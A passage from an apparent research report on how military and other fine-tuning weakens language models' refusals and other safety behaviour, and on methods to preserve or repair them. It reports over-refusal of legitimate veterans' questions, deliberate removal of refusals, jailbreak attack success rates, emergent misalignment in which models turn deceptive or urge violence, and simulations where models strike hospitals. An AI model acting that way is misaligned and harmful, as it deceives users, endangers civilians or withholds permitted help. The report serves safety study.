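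TRACLM may even have gained some refusals. The third version sometimes generated statements that OpenAI had created it, because the general dataset in its training mix contained such statements. They probably came from the outputs of OpenAI's models, which often include refusals too. A refusal test on TRACLM would be useful to anyone planning to deploy it, but it would measure the refusals the model had gained and would not show whether it had lost any.

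Ruiz and Sell evaluated TRACLM with MilBench, which measures Army knowledge. In four of its five tasks, which have 10,000 records each, a model must, for instance, choose a missing word or judge whether one sentence follows another. The fifth has 577 multiple-choice questions from Army courses. The third version of TRACLM answered 69.9% of the course questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary chat version of Mistral 7B and 72.9% for the chat version of Llama 3 8B.

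MilBench can't detect refusals, and its scoring can hide them. The software takes the five most probable first tokens of a response, discards any that are not valid options, and records the most probable of the rest as the model's answer. Suppose a model is about to write "I'm sorry", so "I" is its most probable first token, and the most probable valid option is "B", in third place. MilBench records "B". A model can therefore get full marks for a question it would refuse in conversation.

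Two sources on newer military models also give no refusal rates. racineai's *Mistral Military 24B* (2026) describes a French model made by training a pretrained Mistral model on about 4 billion tokens of military text, then merging the result with Mistral's own chat version. Merging combines the weights of two models, so it could weaken the chat version's refusals even without fine-tuning on questions and answers. The developers report a gain of 6.7 points on a test of military knowledge. They exclude target selection from the intended uses, but this doesn't show how the model responds if asked to do it. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* covers the August 2026 announcement of EdgeRunner-Camo, an open-weight model trained partly on data from CamoGPT, an Army AI system. The announcement claims up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army benchmarks.

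Defense Llama, which Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3, differs from all of these because the company set out to reduce refusals. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who leads the company's federal work, recalls that ordinary models told officers in exercises to seek a diplomatic solution. He says his team had to "find a way to minimize those refusals". Scale AI fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policies, then used human feedback, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides, to adjust the tone. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* gives the example of a planner who needs to work out how an enemy might attack a US base. Any drop in refusals would therefore be largely deliberate and hard to separate from accidental erosion.

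The public evidence for such a drop in refusals is a demonstration with two questions. One asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least damage to a nearby civilian facility, and the other asked about Iran's tactics against coalition forces. Defense Llama answered both questions, while another commercial model declined them. But DefenseScoop does not identify the other model as the original Llama 3, so the demonstration can't show what fine-tuning changed. Scale AI also chose the questions.

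Scale AI's advertising is no better as evidence. One advertisement showed Defense Llama giving advice on blowing up a building. When The Intercept (2024) asked about it, the company replied that its marketing was not meant to represent the product's capabilities accurately.

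## Which safety behaviors weaken first

MIL-DEFLECT measures refusal, but fine-tuning can weaken other safety behaviors too. A team that can run only a few tests needs to know which behaviors are likely to weaken first. "First" can mean either earliest during training or most by the end, and the behavior that weakens earliest may not be the one that weakens most. For example, a model's refusals of harmful requests might fall from 98% to 90% in the first 50 steps and then hold, while its truthfulness stays level for 500 steps and then drops by 30 points. Most studies test a model only before and after training, so they can show how much each behavior changed but not when.

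The best evidence on timing comes from the models that Cao and colleagues saved partway through training. After 25 of 200 steps in the typical run that weakened refusal, the harmfulness probe at the chat template's last token had lost about nine-tenths of the separation it would eventually lose, but harmful compliance had risen by only about two-fifths of its eventual increase, so in this run the internal change came before most of the change in behavior.

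In seven of the eight models, the loss of separation after those 25 steps already distinguished the runs that would weaken refusal from those that would not. The probe could therefore give early warning when comparing runs of one model. No single warning threshold would suit all models, because some Gemma runs with little extra harmful compliance kept only 0.42 to 0.50 of their separation, while Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 in runs that did weaken refusal.

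### Fraud, malware and political campaigning

Qi and colleagues compared harm scores across the 11 kinds of prohibited use in their test. After fine-tuning on harmless data, malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning appeared consistently more vulnerable than the other categories. The pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca or Dolly, and for Llama-2-7b-Chat after training on Alpaca, Dolly or LLaVA-Instruct.

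The paper proposes two possible reasons why some categories of refusal weaken first, but tests neither. The companies' safety training may have covered some categories better than others, or the pretraining text may have. If uneven safety training is the cause, developers could reduce the problem by adding refusal examples in the weak categories. The form of the requests may also matter. A request for a campaign speech or a persuasive email looks much like an ordinary writing task in Alpaca, so the habit of answering such tasks may carry over to these requests more easily than to a request about weapons.

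The agreement between the five runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because every run used the same 30 requests per category. A few requests that barely count as harmful would raise their category's score in every run. The categories are also so small that a harmful-answer rate of 16% in one of them would have a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) partly replicates the result with the same benchmark and newer models. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers only about malware, political campaigning and privacy. Training on reasoning or medical tasks increased its harmful answers in every category, most of all in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also gave many harmful answers about fraud and political campaigning after fine-tuning. However, it had answered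 harmful requests in more categories than Llama before fine-tuning, so a high rate afterward does not necessarily mean a large increase. Economic harm did not stand out in either model.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with harmless data on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), covers three mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 4 Scout. After training on harmful data, the models were particularly vulnerable to requests about fraud and privacy.

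Fraud is the only category that stands out in all three studies. The subjects where refusals weakened are close to some military work, such as cyber operations, deceiving an enemy and influence campaigns. A test with only weapons questions could miss the largest losses in refusals, although none of these studies used military requests.

Combining scores from different test sets into one ranking would be a mistake. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that a single Llama-3.1-8B model trained on medical data had a refusal score of 0.795 on HarmBench and 0.221 on AdvBench. A gap that large between two general test sets could easily hide a real difference between subjects.

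The starting model is also a poor guide to which individual requests a fine-tuned model will answer. Cao and colleagues found that a probe on the aligned starting model had not scored most of these requests as borderline. The starting model's scores were little better than chance at separating the requests that the fine-tuned model later answered from those it still refused, while the fine-tuned model's own scores separated them fairly well. A team therefore can't find the weak points by looking only for requests that the starting model nearly answers.

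### Deflection, truthfulness and injected instructions

A model might go from refusing to deflecting before it complies. Cao and colleagues' study of 138 models counted refusals and deflections together as safe, so it can't show how often this happens. One example suggests that it sometimes happens. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B responded to a dangerous biology request with a warning instead of its stock refusal. The request's score at the template's last token had dropped from 0.97 to 0.30, most of the way to the average for harmless requests. The judge still labeled the answer a refusal, so the change did not affect the compliance rate.

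Recognition of harm weakened least in those models. *DataShield* (2026) similarly concludes that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's perception of harm intact but makes it more compliant overall. There is much less evidence on resistance to injected instructions. In the cybersecurity experiment by ElZemity and colleagues, this resistance fell about as much as resistance to harmful requests, but the training data included attacks.

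*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) directly compares truthfulness with refusal. The study used LoRA to train three chat models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights on medical, legal and financial data. It measured truthfulness as the share of probability a model gives to the true answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often draw fluent but false answers. It measured refusals with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.

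Gemma-2 2B's truthfulness score fell by 0.056 to 0.069 after medical or financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B's rose by about 0.02 after legal or financial training. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by an average of 0.033 in the models that had safety training. Paramkusham concludes that fine-tuning mainly reduces truthfulness, but after medical training, Gemma-2 2B's success rate for harmful requests rose by 0.103, more than its truthfulness score fell. Equal changes on the two measures may not be equally serious, because truthfulness is scored as a share of probability and harmful success as a share of requests.

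The study also shows that a scoring error can easily be mistaken for lost refusals. The first scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" but did not recognize curly apostrophes, so it missed many of Llama's refusals and made harmful requests appear several times as successful as they were. Fixing the error eliminated the apparent collapse in safety.

### Guardrails on offline devices

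Runtime guardrails are separate software, so fine-tuning the model does not change them, but it can change their catch rate by changing the text they receive. If training on field manuals makes answers terse and full of abbreviations, a filter tuned on ordinary chat may miss more of the answers it should block.

An offline device may have no guardrail, because it runs only what someone has installed on it. A guardrail is often a second model, which takes up memory and can slow each answer, so a team has a reason to leave it out.

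### Broad misalignment after narrow training

A model shows broad misalignment, also called emergent misalignment, when it gives harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions unrelated to its training data. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

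Later tests found that the effect is real but uneven. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, training one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure copy shows the damage from training on any code, so the difference between the copies isolates the effect of the insecure content.

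GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of the 12 open-weight models did so with both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights. With gpt-oss-20b, the starting point for EdgeRunner 20B, the insecure copy scored as better aligned than the secure one. Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and misaligned all 12 models in that experiment. This may be partly because the test questions were about harm and safety, which are close to the subject of that training.

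These runs also show that the behavior that weakens more often does not necessarily weaken earlier. Fine-tuning on insecure code significantly reduced truthfulness in 13 combinations of model and seed, but reduced the broader alignment score in only 7. Both fell in five combinations. Of these, truthfulness held longer than alignment in three, both held until the same checkpoint in one, and truthfulness clearly fell first in one.

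Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior after training eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets. They express each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *r* is the rate of the bad behavior. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, the rate has risen by 17 of a possible 40 points, so Δ is 0.425. If the model had started at 5%, the same rise would be 17 of a possible 95 points, and Δ would be 0.18.

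Deception shifted most for nine of the 13 datasets, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shifted least. However, the scale makes large shifts more likely for deception, because the models started with deception rates between 46% and 70%. Seven of the eight models became clearly more deceptive, while Qwen3.8-27B barely changed. A refusal test would not have detected most of these changes, because average refusal rates across the datasets moved by between −6.3 and +3.8 points, even in models whose other behavior changed greatly.

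The data that typically cause broad misalignment contain answers that would harm a person who relied on them, such as code with security holes the user doesn't know about or reckless medical advice. For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. Accurate military data, such as doctrine, resemble the good answers, because even a manual on deceiving an enemy gives its own reader correct information.

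Some military records are less clearly safe. An exercise file may have the model play a ruthless adversary, and a cyber dataset may contain working malware without explaining its purpose. Programs that turn manuals into questions and answers can also introduce errors. Paramkusham added misleading statements to about 60% of the training examples without systematically worsening truthfulness or refusals, which suggests that ordinary noise may do little harm, but most of those changes affected the questions, not the answers. Domingues and colleagues also cite experiments in which harmless-looking examples, such as unusual aesthetic preferences, led to broad misalignment, so checking each record for harmful content does not guarantee a safe model.

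Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defense ministry that trains a model to refuse less could accidentally make it deceive its users and sabotage systems. Their experiments did not test this scenario, which remains speculative. They trained models on bad code and bad medical advice, not on helpful answers to soldiers' questions.

### Knowledge of the rules and choice of targets

Two military benchmarks cover behavior that civilian tests leave out, but neither compares a model before and after military fine-tuning. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know the rules that bind US forces. Three language models wrote its multiple-choice questions from documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement (which state when troops may use force) and military ethics, and people then checked them. One of the 519 questions is about what limits an attack on a valuable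 target that would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

Johns and colleagues tested 21 models, whose average accuracy ranged from about 81% to 95%. Questions about moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees were among the hardest. Refusals were rare. Qwen3 Next 80B refused the most, at nine questions, or 1.7%. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the questions, compared with 25.8% of the veterans' questions in MIL-DEFLECT.

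The format explains part of this gap. A model can choose the lawful option with a single letter, without writing anything a soldier could use in an attack. ARMOR's questions also mostly ask what a rule requires, while the veterans' questions ask for open-ended help. How the questions were chosen probably matters too. Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to avoid violence, so that keywords would not set off safety filters, but the veterans deliberately wrote questions a chat model was likely to refuse. Even after the review, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered a few refusals.

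ARMOR can't detect the loss of a useful refusal because all of its questions are legitimate and Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure. Training on doctrine would probably raise a model's accuracy, so its ARMOR score could improve even if the training also made it more willing to plan an unlawful attack. Johns and colleagues also suggest using the questions to train a small model that checks a larger system's output for violations of doctrine. The smaller model could serve as a guardrail on an offline device if the unit using the device installs it and leaves it on.

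*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which actions models chose in a simulated air conflict. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a power plant or a railway station, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

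| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even Llama 3.1's civilian strikes were a small share of the possible actions. But a low rate is not reassuring, because deliberately attacking a civilian target is unlawful. Dual-use strikes are harder to judge because some would be lawful. Drinkall used past conflicts to estimate the civilian deaths from each civilian or dual-use strike, and the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with single questions could miss this increase.

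The simulation does not measure refusal, because nobody ordered the models to hit a hospital and they could always choose another action. But listing the hospital among the available actions may have suggested that striking it was acceptable. Running the simulation on a model before and after military fine-tuning would show whether its choice of targets changed, but finding a moderate effect would take more than 30 simulations of each version. With 30 of each, if about a third included a civilian strike, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 24 percentage points.

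### How far a ranking is possible

The internal harmfulness signal just before the answer weakens before most of the rise in harmful compliance, and this is the only order in time that the evidence supports. Safety behaviors seem to weaken most on fraud, followed by political campaigning and malware. No study seems to have tracked flat refusal, deflection, truthfulness and resistance to injected instructions in the same models during harmless fine-tuning, so any order among them would be a guess.

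There is even less evidence on military behaviors. No published study seems to have tested, before and after military fine-tuning, whether a model declines an unlawful strike request, notices that a target list includes a clinic, or points out that a legal review is missing. Nor does any seem to have tested whether it ignores instructions planted in a captured document or tells a commander that the intelligence does not support a conclusion. EdgeRunner AI could start by testing gpt-oss-20b and EdgeRunner 20B on pairs of strike requests that differ in one fact, such as whether the building is an empty storehouse or a working clinic.

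## Which refusals to keep, and experiments on keeping them

Before a team can tell whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's refusals, it has to decide which refusals it wants to keep. Buyers, military developers and AI companies have given different answers in public, and most of them are vague. Researchers who try to preserve refusals have mostly avoided the choice by trying to keep whatever refusals the starting model had.

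### The contract clause on "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's deliverables under a Pentagon contract include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the contract defines as models for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". This clause is the most explicit public sign of what a buyer wants. It appears in document P00003, which expands a 2025 prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit and published it in September 2026.

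OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and nothing in the release was labeled a draft. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded version, P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the published document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said the correct document would follow. No corrected version seems to have become public since. The next contract update, dated February 27, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text below it.

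OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for the wording, so the clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, whichever version the two sides signed. It isn't evidence of how any model behaves. The clause doesn't set a refusal rate or describe the requests that the model should rarely refuse, and a rate means little unless we know which requests it covers. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of the veterans' questions in MIL-DEFLECT but noticeably fewer of the variations on them. A vendor could also reach a low rate in different ways, such as answering more of soldiers' legitimate questions, answering unlawful ones as well, or training the model to deflect.

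### What each side would keep

EdgeRunner AI's position is narrower than the title of its paper on "eliminating refusals" suggests. FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only the safety behaviors that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. They write that many others "can and should be preserved", including protections against harassment, sexual material, deceptive content, the exposure of personal information and unlawful impersonation. They would also keep these models away from vulnerable people such as children. Yet in their conclusion they call for eliminating refusals and deflections entirely, by training models from scratch without the safety data that cause them. These positions are consistent only if "refusals" means refusals of legitimate military questions. The company has a practical reason to prefer new training, because removing refusals from its finished model somewhat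 reduced its accuracy on military tasks.

The mission test is also hard to apply. Deceptive content is on the list of behaviors that might stay, but deceiving an enemy is a normal part of war. Refusing to plan an unlawful strike stops someone from carrying out what they see as their mission, so a rule based on the mission might not keep that refusal, even though a rule based on the law would.

AI companies mostly state their limits as rules on how customers may use a model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named two limits when he announced the agreement on classified networks: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* gives contract wording against "unconstrained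 monitoring" of US persons' private information, and adds that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will stay involved. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* describes agreements on broader terms, covering "lawful operational use", with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and five other companies.

Anthropic refused to sign a similar deal unless it banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned that decision in August 2026.

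A limit on use is hard to turn into a refusal. A request to match a list of phone numbers with names looks the same whether the numbers belong to a foreign militia or to protesters in Ohio. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its published limits, but the model can do this only when the request reveals the use. When it doesn't, enforcing the limits depends on people who can see the context. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract.

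Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to companies judging their own risks. The 2025 contracts have OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic give the Pentagon forecasts of the dangers of future models. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection also applies to a company that measures the refusals of its own military model. Her reading of the "minimal refusal" clause as few safeguards or none is less certain. She said only that it was "likely", and a model that rarely refuses can still run behind a filter or under human review, although a busy headquarters can bypass either.

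### Adding refusals to the training data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tried the simplest way to keep refusals, mixing examples of harmful requests and refusals into the Alpaca data. Training on Alpaca alone had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. The rate was 21.8% with 250 refusal examples in the mix, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000.

The best of these mixes prevented less than half of the increase. The mix with 1,000 examples did no better than the one with 250, though the differences between the three mixes are small enough to be chance. The examples made up 0.5% to 2% of the data. Matching those shares in EdgeRunner's 1.6 million records would take roughly 8,000 to 32,000 refusals.

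The timing of safety examples may matter more than their number, since the ten that repaired Guo and colleagues' model came after the harmless training instead of during it. Choosing the examples is the hard part for a military team, because a few hundred refusals of questions about explosives could easily teach a model to refuse questions about clearing mines.

### Protecting refusals during training

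*RefusalGuard* takes a different approach and restricts what training may change inside the model. The method first finds a small set of directions in the aligned model's hidden states that are associated with refusing. It then leaves the original weights fixed and trains small edits to the hidden states, with a penalty for any edit that moves a state along the refusal directions. In simplified form, the training loss is

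$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert P(\tilde h-h)\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the hidden state before the edit and *h̃* the state after it. *P* keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If an edit moves the state by 3 along a refusal direction and by 4 in an unrelated direction, the penalty is 9λ, because the movement of 4 adds nothing. The model can thus learn medicine or math through changes in other directions without being penalized.

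The table compares the method with ordinary LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B after harmless training. The ranges cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded, LoRA | Harmful requests that succeeded, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 33–38% | 4–5% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 4–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
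| OpenOrca | 35–40% | 5–6% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The loss of accuracy appears small, at about two points. In a harsher test, the researchers trained the model on ten harmful examples. Harmful requests then succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with 69% to 75% for LoRA, but accuracy on three general tests was 6.5 to 9 points lower.

LoRA and RefusalGuard train different parts of the model, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the penalty. A better test in the same paper changes only the penalty's weight, λ. Without the penalty, harmful requests succeeded 41% of the time and the useful-task score was 78.1%. At λ = 0.1, the figures were 12% and 77.2%. At λ = 0.5, harmful success was 7%, the same as before any training, but the task score fell to 74.9%. Most of the protection therefore came with a loss of only 0.9 points in the task score, and the last 5-point drop in harmful success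 came with a further loss of 2.3 points.

Another team needs to confirm these results because the paper's safety scores are so inconsistent with one another. The paper also doesn't measure false refusals, so a model that had become too cautious would have scored well on safety.

### Repairing refusals afterwards

SPECTRA, the repair method that Chhabra and colleagues tested on medical, legal and financial models, works on a model that someone has already fine-tuned. It needs no further training, but it does need the original chat model. The researchers subtract the original model's average hidden state for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones, which gives a refusal direction *r*. They next run harmful requests through the fine-tuned model to find the part of a layer's output that is most active on such requests. Finally they alter that layer's weights so that an output *h*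 becomes

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r\cdot\Pi h)\,r$$

Π keeps the part of the output that is active on harmful requests, and the product *r* · Π*h* measures how strongly that part already points toward refusal. SPECTRA amplifies this signal, which fine-tuning has weakened, by multiplying the product by α to set the size of the push toward refusal. With α at 0.1, a product of 8 gives a push of 0.8, while a product of 0.2 gives a push of only 0.02.

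The researchers also tried a simpler version of the repair that took the refusal direction from the fine-tuned model. On the medical version of Llama-2, this lowered the success rate of the automated GCG attack only from 31% to 25%, while the original model's direction lowered it to 4%. A team that might need such a repair should therefore keep a copy of the original weights.

The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the full SPECTRA repair. The last column is the change in false refusals, in percentage points, on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions.

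| Fine-tuned model | GCG attack | GPTFuzz attack | Requests from own field | Change in false refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, medical | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-2, legal | 66 → 43 | 15.0 → 13.0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama-2, financial | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2, financial | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

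The Gemma models improved greatly, but the financial Llama barely improved. Its rate on financial requests fell from 8.5% to 7.1%, a difference of two requests out of 142. GCG still succeeded 43% of the time against the legal Llama, which is perhaps the closest of the five to a model trained on regulations. Chhabra and colleagues also chose the strength of the repair separately for each model, so it may not work as well on a new model without similar tuning.

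The repair did little visible damage to the models' knowledge. Scores on two medical tests did not change, and those on the legal and financial tests rose or fell by a few points. The financial Gemma became much safer but had the largest losses, dropping 5 points on one reading test and 3.5 on a test of logical inference. Many of the scores on general tests differ by multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so a real loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed in the other models.

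SPECTRA raised false refusals on the same Alpaca instructions by an average of only 0.2 points, compared with 7.5 to 94 points for five other methods of restoring refusals. But ordinary instructions are an easy test, because few resemble anything a chat model would decline.

### Preserving safety or learning less

A method can keep a model's refusals intact by preventing it from learning anything. Reports on protective methods should therefore state how much of the new task the model learned, and compare it with what ordinary fine-tuning would have taught. One simple measure is the share of the gain in accuracy that survives:

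$$\text{share kept}=\frac{A_{\text{protected}}-A_{\text{start}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}-A_{\text{start}}}$$

*A* is accuracy on the new task. The results for RefusalGuard don't allow this calculation, because the paper doesn't give the model's accuracy before training. After training on MedQA, ordinary LoRA scored 79.2% and RefusalGuard 77.5%. If the starting model scored 65%, RefusalGuard kept 88% of the gain. If it scored 77%, RefusalGuard kept less than a quarter of the gain, and the model learned almost nothing despite finishing only 1.7 points below ordinary LoRA.

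Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, published the missing numbers for another method, SafeLoRA. SafeLoRA compares the weights of a chat model with those of the pretrained model it came from, and treats the difference as the direction of safety training. After ordinary LoRA training, it checks how well each change to the weights fits this direction, and if the fit is poor, keeps only the part of the change that lies along it. The method needs no extra data, but it does need the pretrained weights, which some developers don't release.

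The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen chat models on tasks with checkable answers, using several LoRA settings and up to five passes through the data. They tested the models on 1,840 harmful requests and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judge the answers. They reported results for the most accurate LoRA version and for the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA versions. The table shows two of the tasks for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of the gain kept is calculated from their accuracy figures.

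| Task and version | Accuracy | Share of gain kept | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math (GSM8K), before training | 45.9% | – | 5.1% |
| Math, LoRA | 68.5% | 100% | 6.9% |
| Math, safest SafeLoRA | 49.7% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Math, most accurate SafeLoRA | 67.8% | 97% | 3.2% |
| Science questions, before training | 48.1% | – | 5.1% |
| Science questions, LoRA | 74.1% | 100% | 3.6% |
| Science questions, safest SafeLoRA | 67.7% | 76% | 3.3% |
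| Science questions, most accurate SafeLoRA | 69.9% | 84% | 6.7% |

The safest math model achieved only 17% of the gain from ordinary training, so its good safety score is weak evidence that refusals can be preserved in a useful model. The most accurate math version was a success, since it kept nearly the whole gain and gave less than half as many harmful answers as the LoRA version. But on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version was less accurate and more harmful than plain LoRA. Results for the Qwen models were just as inconsistent. SafeLoRA improved accuracy and safety for the smaller model on math, but worsened both for the larger one on science.

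The comparison also slightly favors SafeLoRA, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues searched its many versions for the safest one but reported only the most accurate version of LoRA. A similar search might have found a LoRA version that gave fewer harmful answers.

Part of the apparent benefit of a protective method can come from the judge's errors. After ordinary LoRA training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, one of the Qwen models often answered harmful requests with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard, labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. The most accurate version of this model had a measured harm rate of 48.7%, and the safest SafeLoRA version had 4.5%. SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, so an unknown part of that drop may come from readable answers instead of preserved refusals. A military team that trains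 on filled-in forms or one-word labels could see the same false alarms.

There is less reason to suspect that SPECTRA makes the model learn less, because the model has already learned its subject before the repair and its scores barely change afterwards. But SPECTRA and RefusalGuard have not been tested with the same models, training data and judge, so there is no good basis for choosing between them. A lower learning rate may also protect refusals with little downside, and any new method should have to protect them better at equal accuracy.

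### Whether these methods suit a military model

All of these methods aim to preserve the starting model's behavior, which is often the wrong goal for defense. If RefusalGuard worked perfectly on gpt-oss-20b, the model would still refuse nearly every question the veterans wrote. EdgeRunner 20B's refusals survived military training without any protective method, and the company treated them as a problem to solve. Choosing a starting model with fewer false refusals, such as DeepSeek R1, therefore matters at least as much as choosing a method.

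SPECTRA could even make false refusals worse. It strengthens a refusal signal in proportion to the signal's size, and a legitimate question about ambushes or explosives probably produces a larger signal than a request for a cake recipe. The Alpaca test contained too few such questions to show this effect, but running a repaired military model on MIL-DEFLECT would show whether it occurs.

A military force would want a method that keeps refusals of unlawful requests and drops refusals of lawful ones. FitzGerald and colleagues argue for selective removal but did not test it, and they do not sort refusals by legal category. Their results show that the two kinds of refusal need not change together. One of their modified models still refused 87% of harmful civilian requests while answering 29.6% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%. But answering more of the veterans' questions came with a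 large loss of protection elsewhere, as the version that answered 69.5% of them refused only 57% of the civilian requests.

A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same military data, adding pairs of similar requests for only one copy. In each pair, the unlawful request would get a refusal and the lawful one a full answer. The two requests need to be close, because ordinary helpful examples did not prevent most of the false refusals in Xue and colleagues' experiment. The test should use pairs that were in neither copy's training data, and report refusals of unlawful requests separately from answers to lawful ones. The law-of-war subjects in ARMOR 2025 could supply the categories, although its existing questions are all legitimate.

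Many requests would not fit either category. Whether a strike on a warehouse is lawful can depend on who is inside, what the attackers expect to gain and what precautions they have taken. A short request may mention none of this, leaving the model unable to tell whether it should refuse or answer in full. The best response may be to ask for the missing facts or point out that a legal review is absent, but MIL-DEFLECT would probably count either one as a deflection.

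## What to expect from doctrine, intelligence reports and targeting records

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of an aligned chat model's answers to harmful requests before and after training on doctrine, intelligence reports or targeting records. The predictions below are therefore inferred from related experiments, and each is given with the result it is based on. They assume that the team starts with an aligned chat model and does no further refusal training.

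### Doctrine questions and answers

Harmful compliance will probably rise by less than 5 percentage points if a team trains a model on narrow factual questions, such as who approves a convoy's route, with answers of a sentence or two and a learning rate of about one millionth. This inference rests on EdgeRunner 20B, whose refusals of military questions barely changed under similarly gentle training, and on short runs by Cao and colleagues, in which training on medical exam questions left refusals almost intact. Neither result matches this case exactly, because the first measured refusals of legitimate questions and the second used civilian data.

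Fine-tuning on broad instructions with helpful answers, such as requests to draft a patrol briefing or compare two river crossings, is riskier. With the settings Cao and colleagues used, the rise is likely to be 10 points or more. Their instruction-style data had that effect in most LoRA runs and every full fine-tuning run.

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) built a military dataset of this broad kind by using language models to turn US doctrine and ten years of official defense news into 255,000 questions and answers. The eight task types range from explaining a doctrinal concept to assessing the uncertainties in a recent event. However, they started from a pretrained Qwen3-8B model instead of the chat version, and their main results cover knowledge and general ability, so the finished model can't be used to test the prediction.

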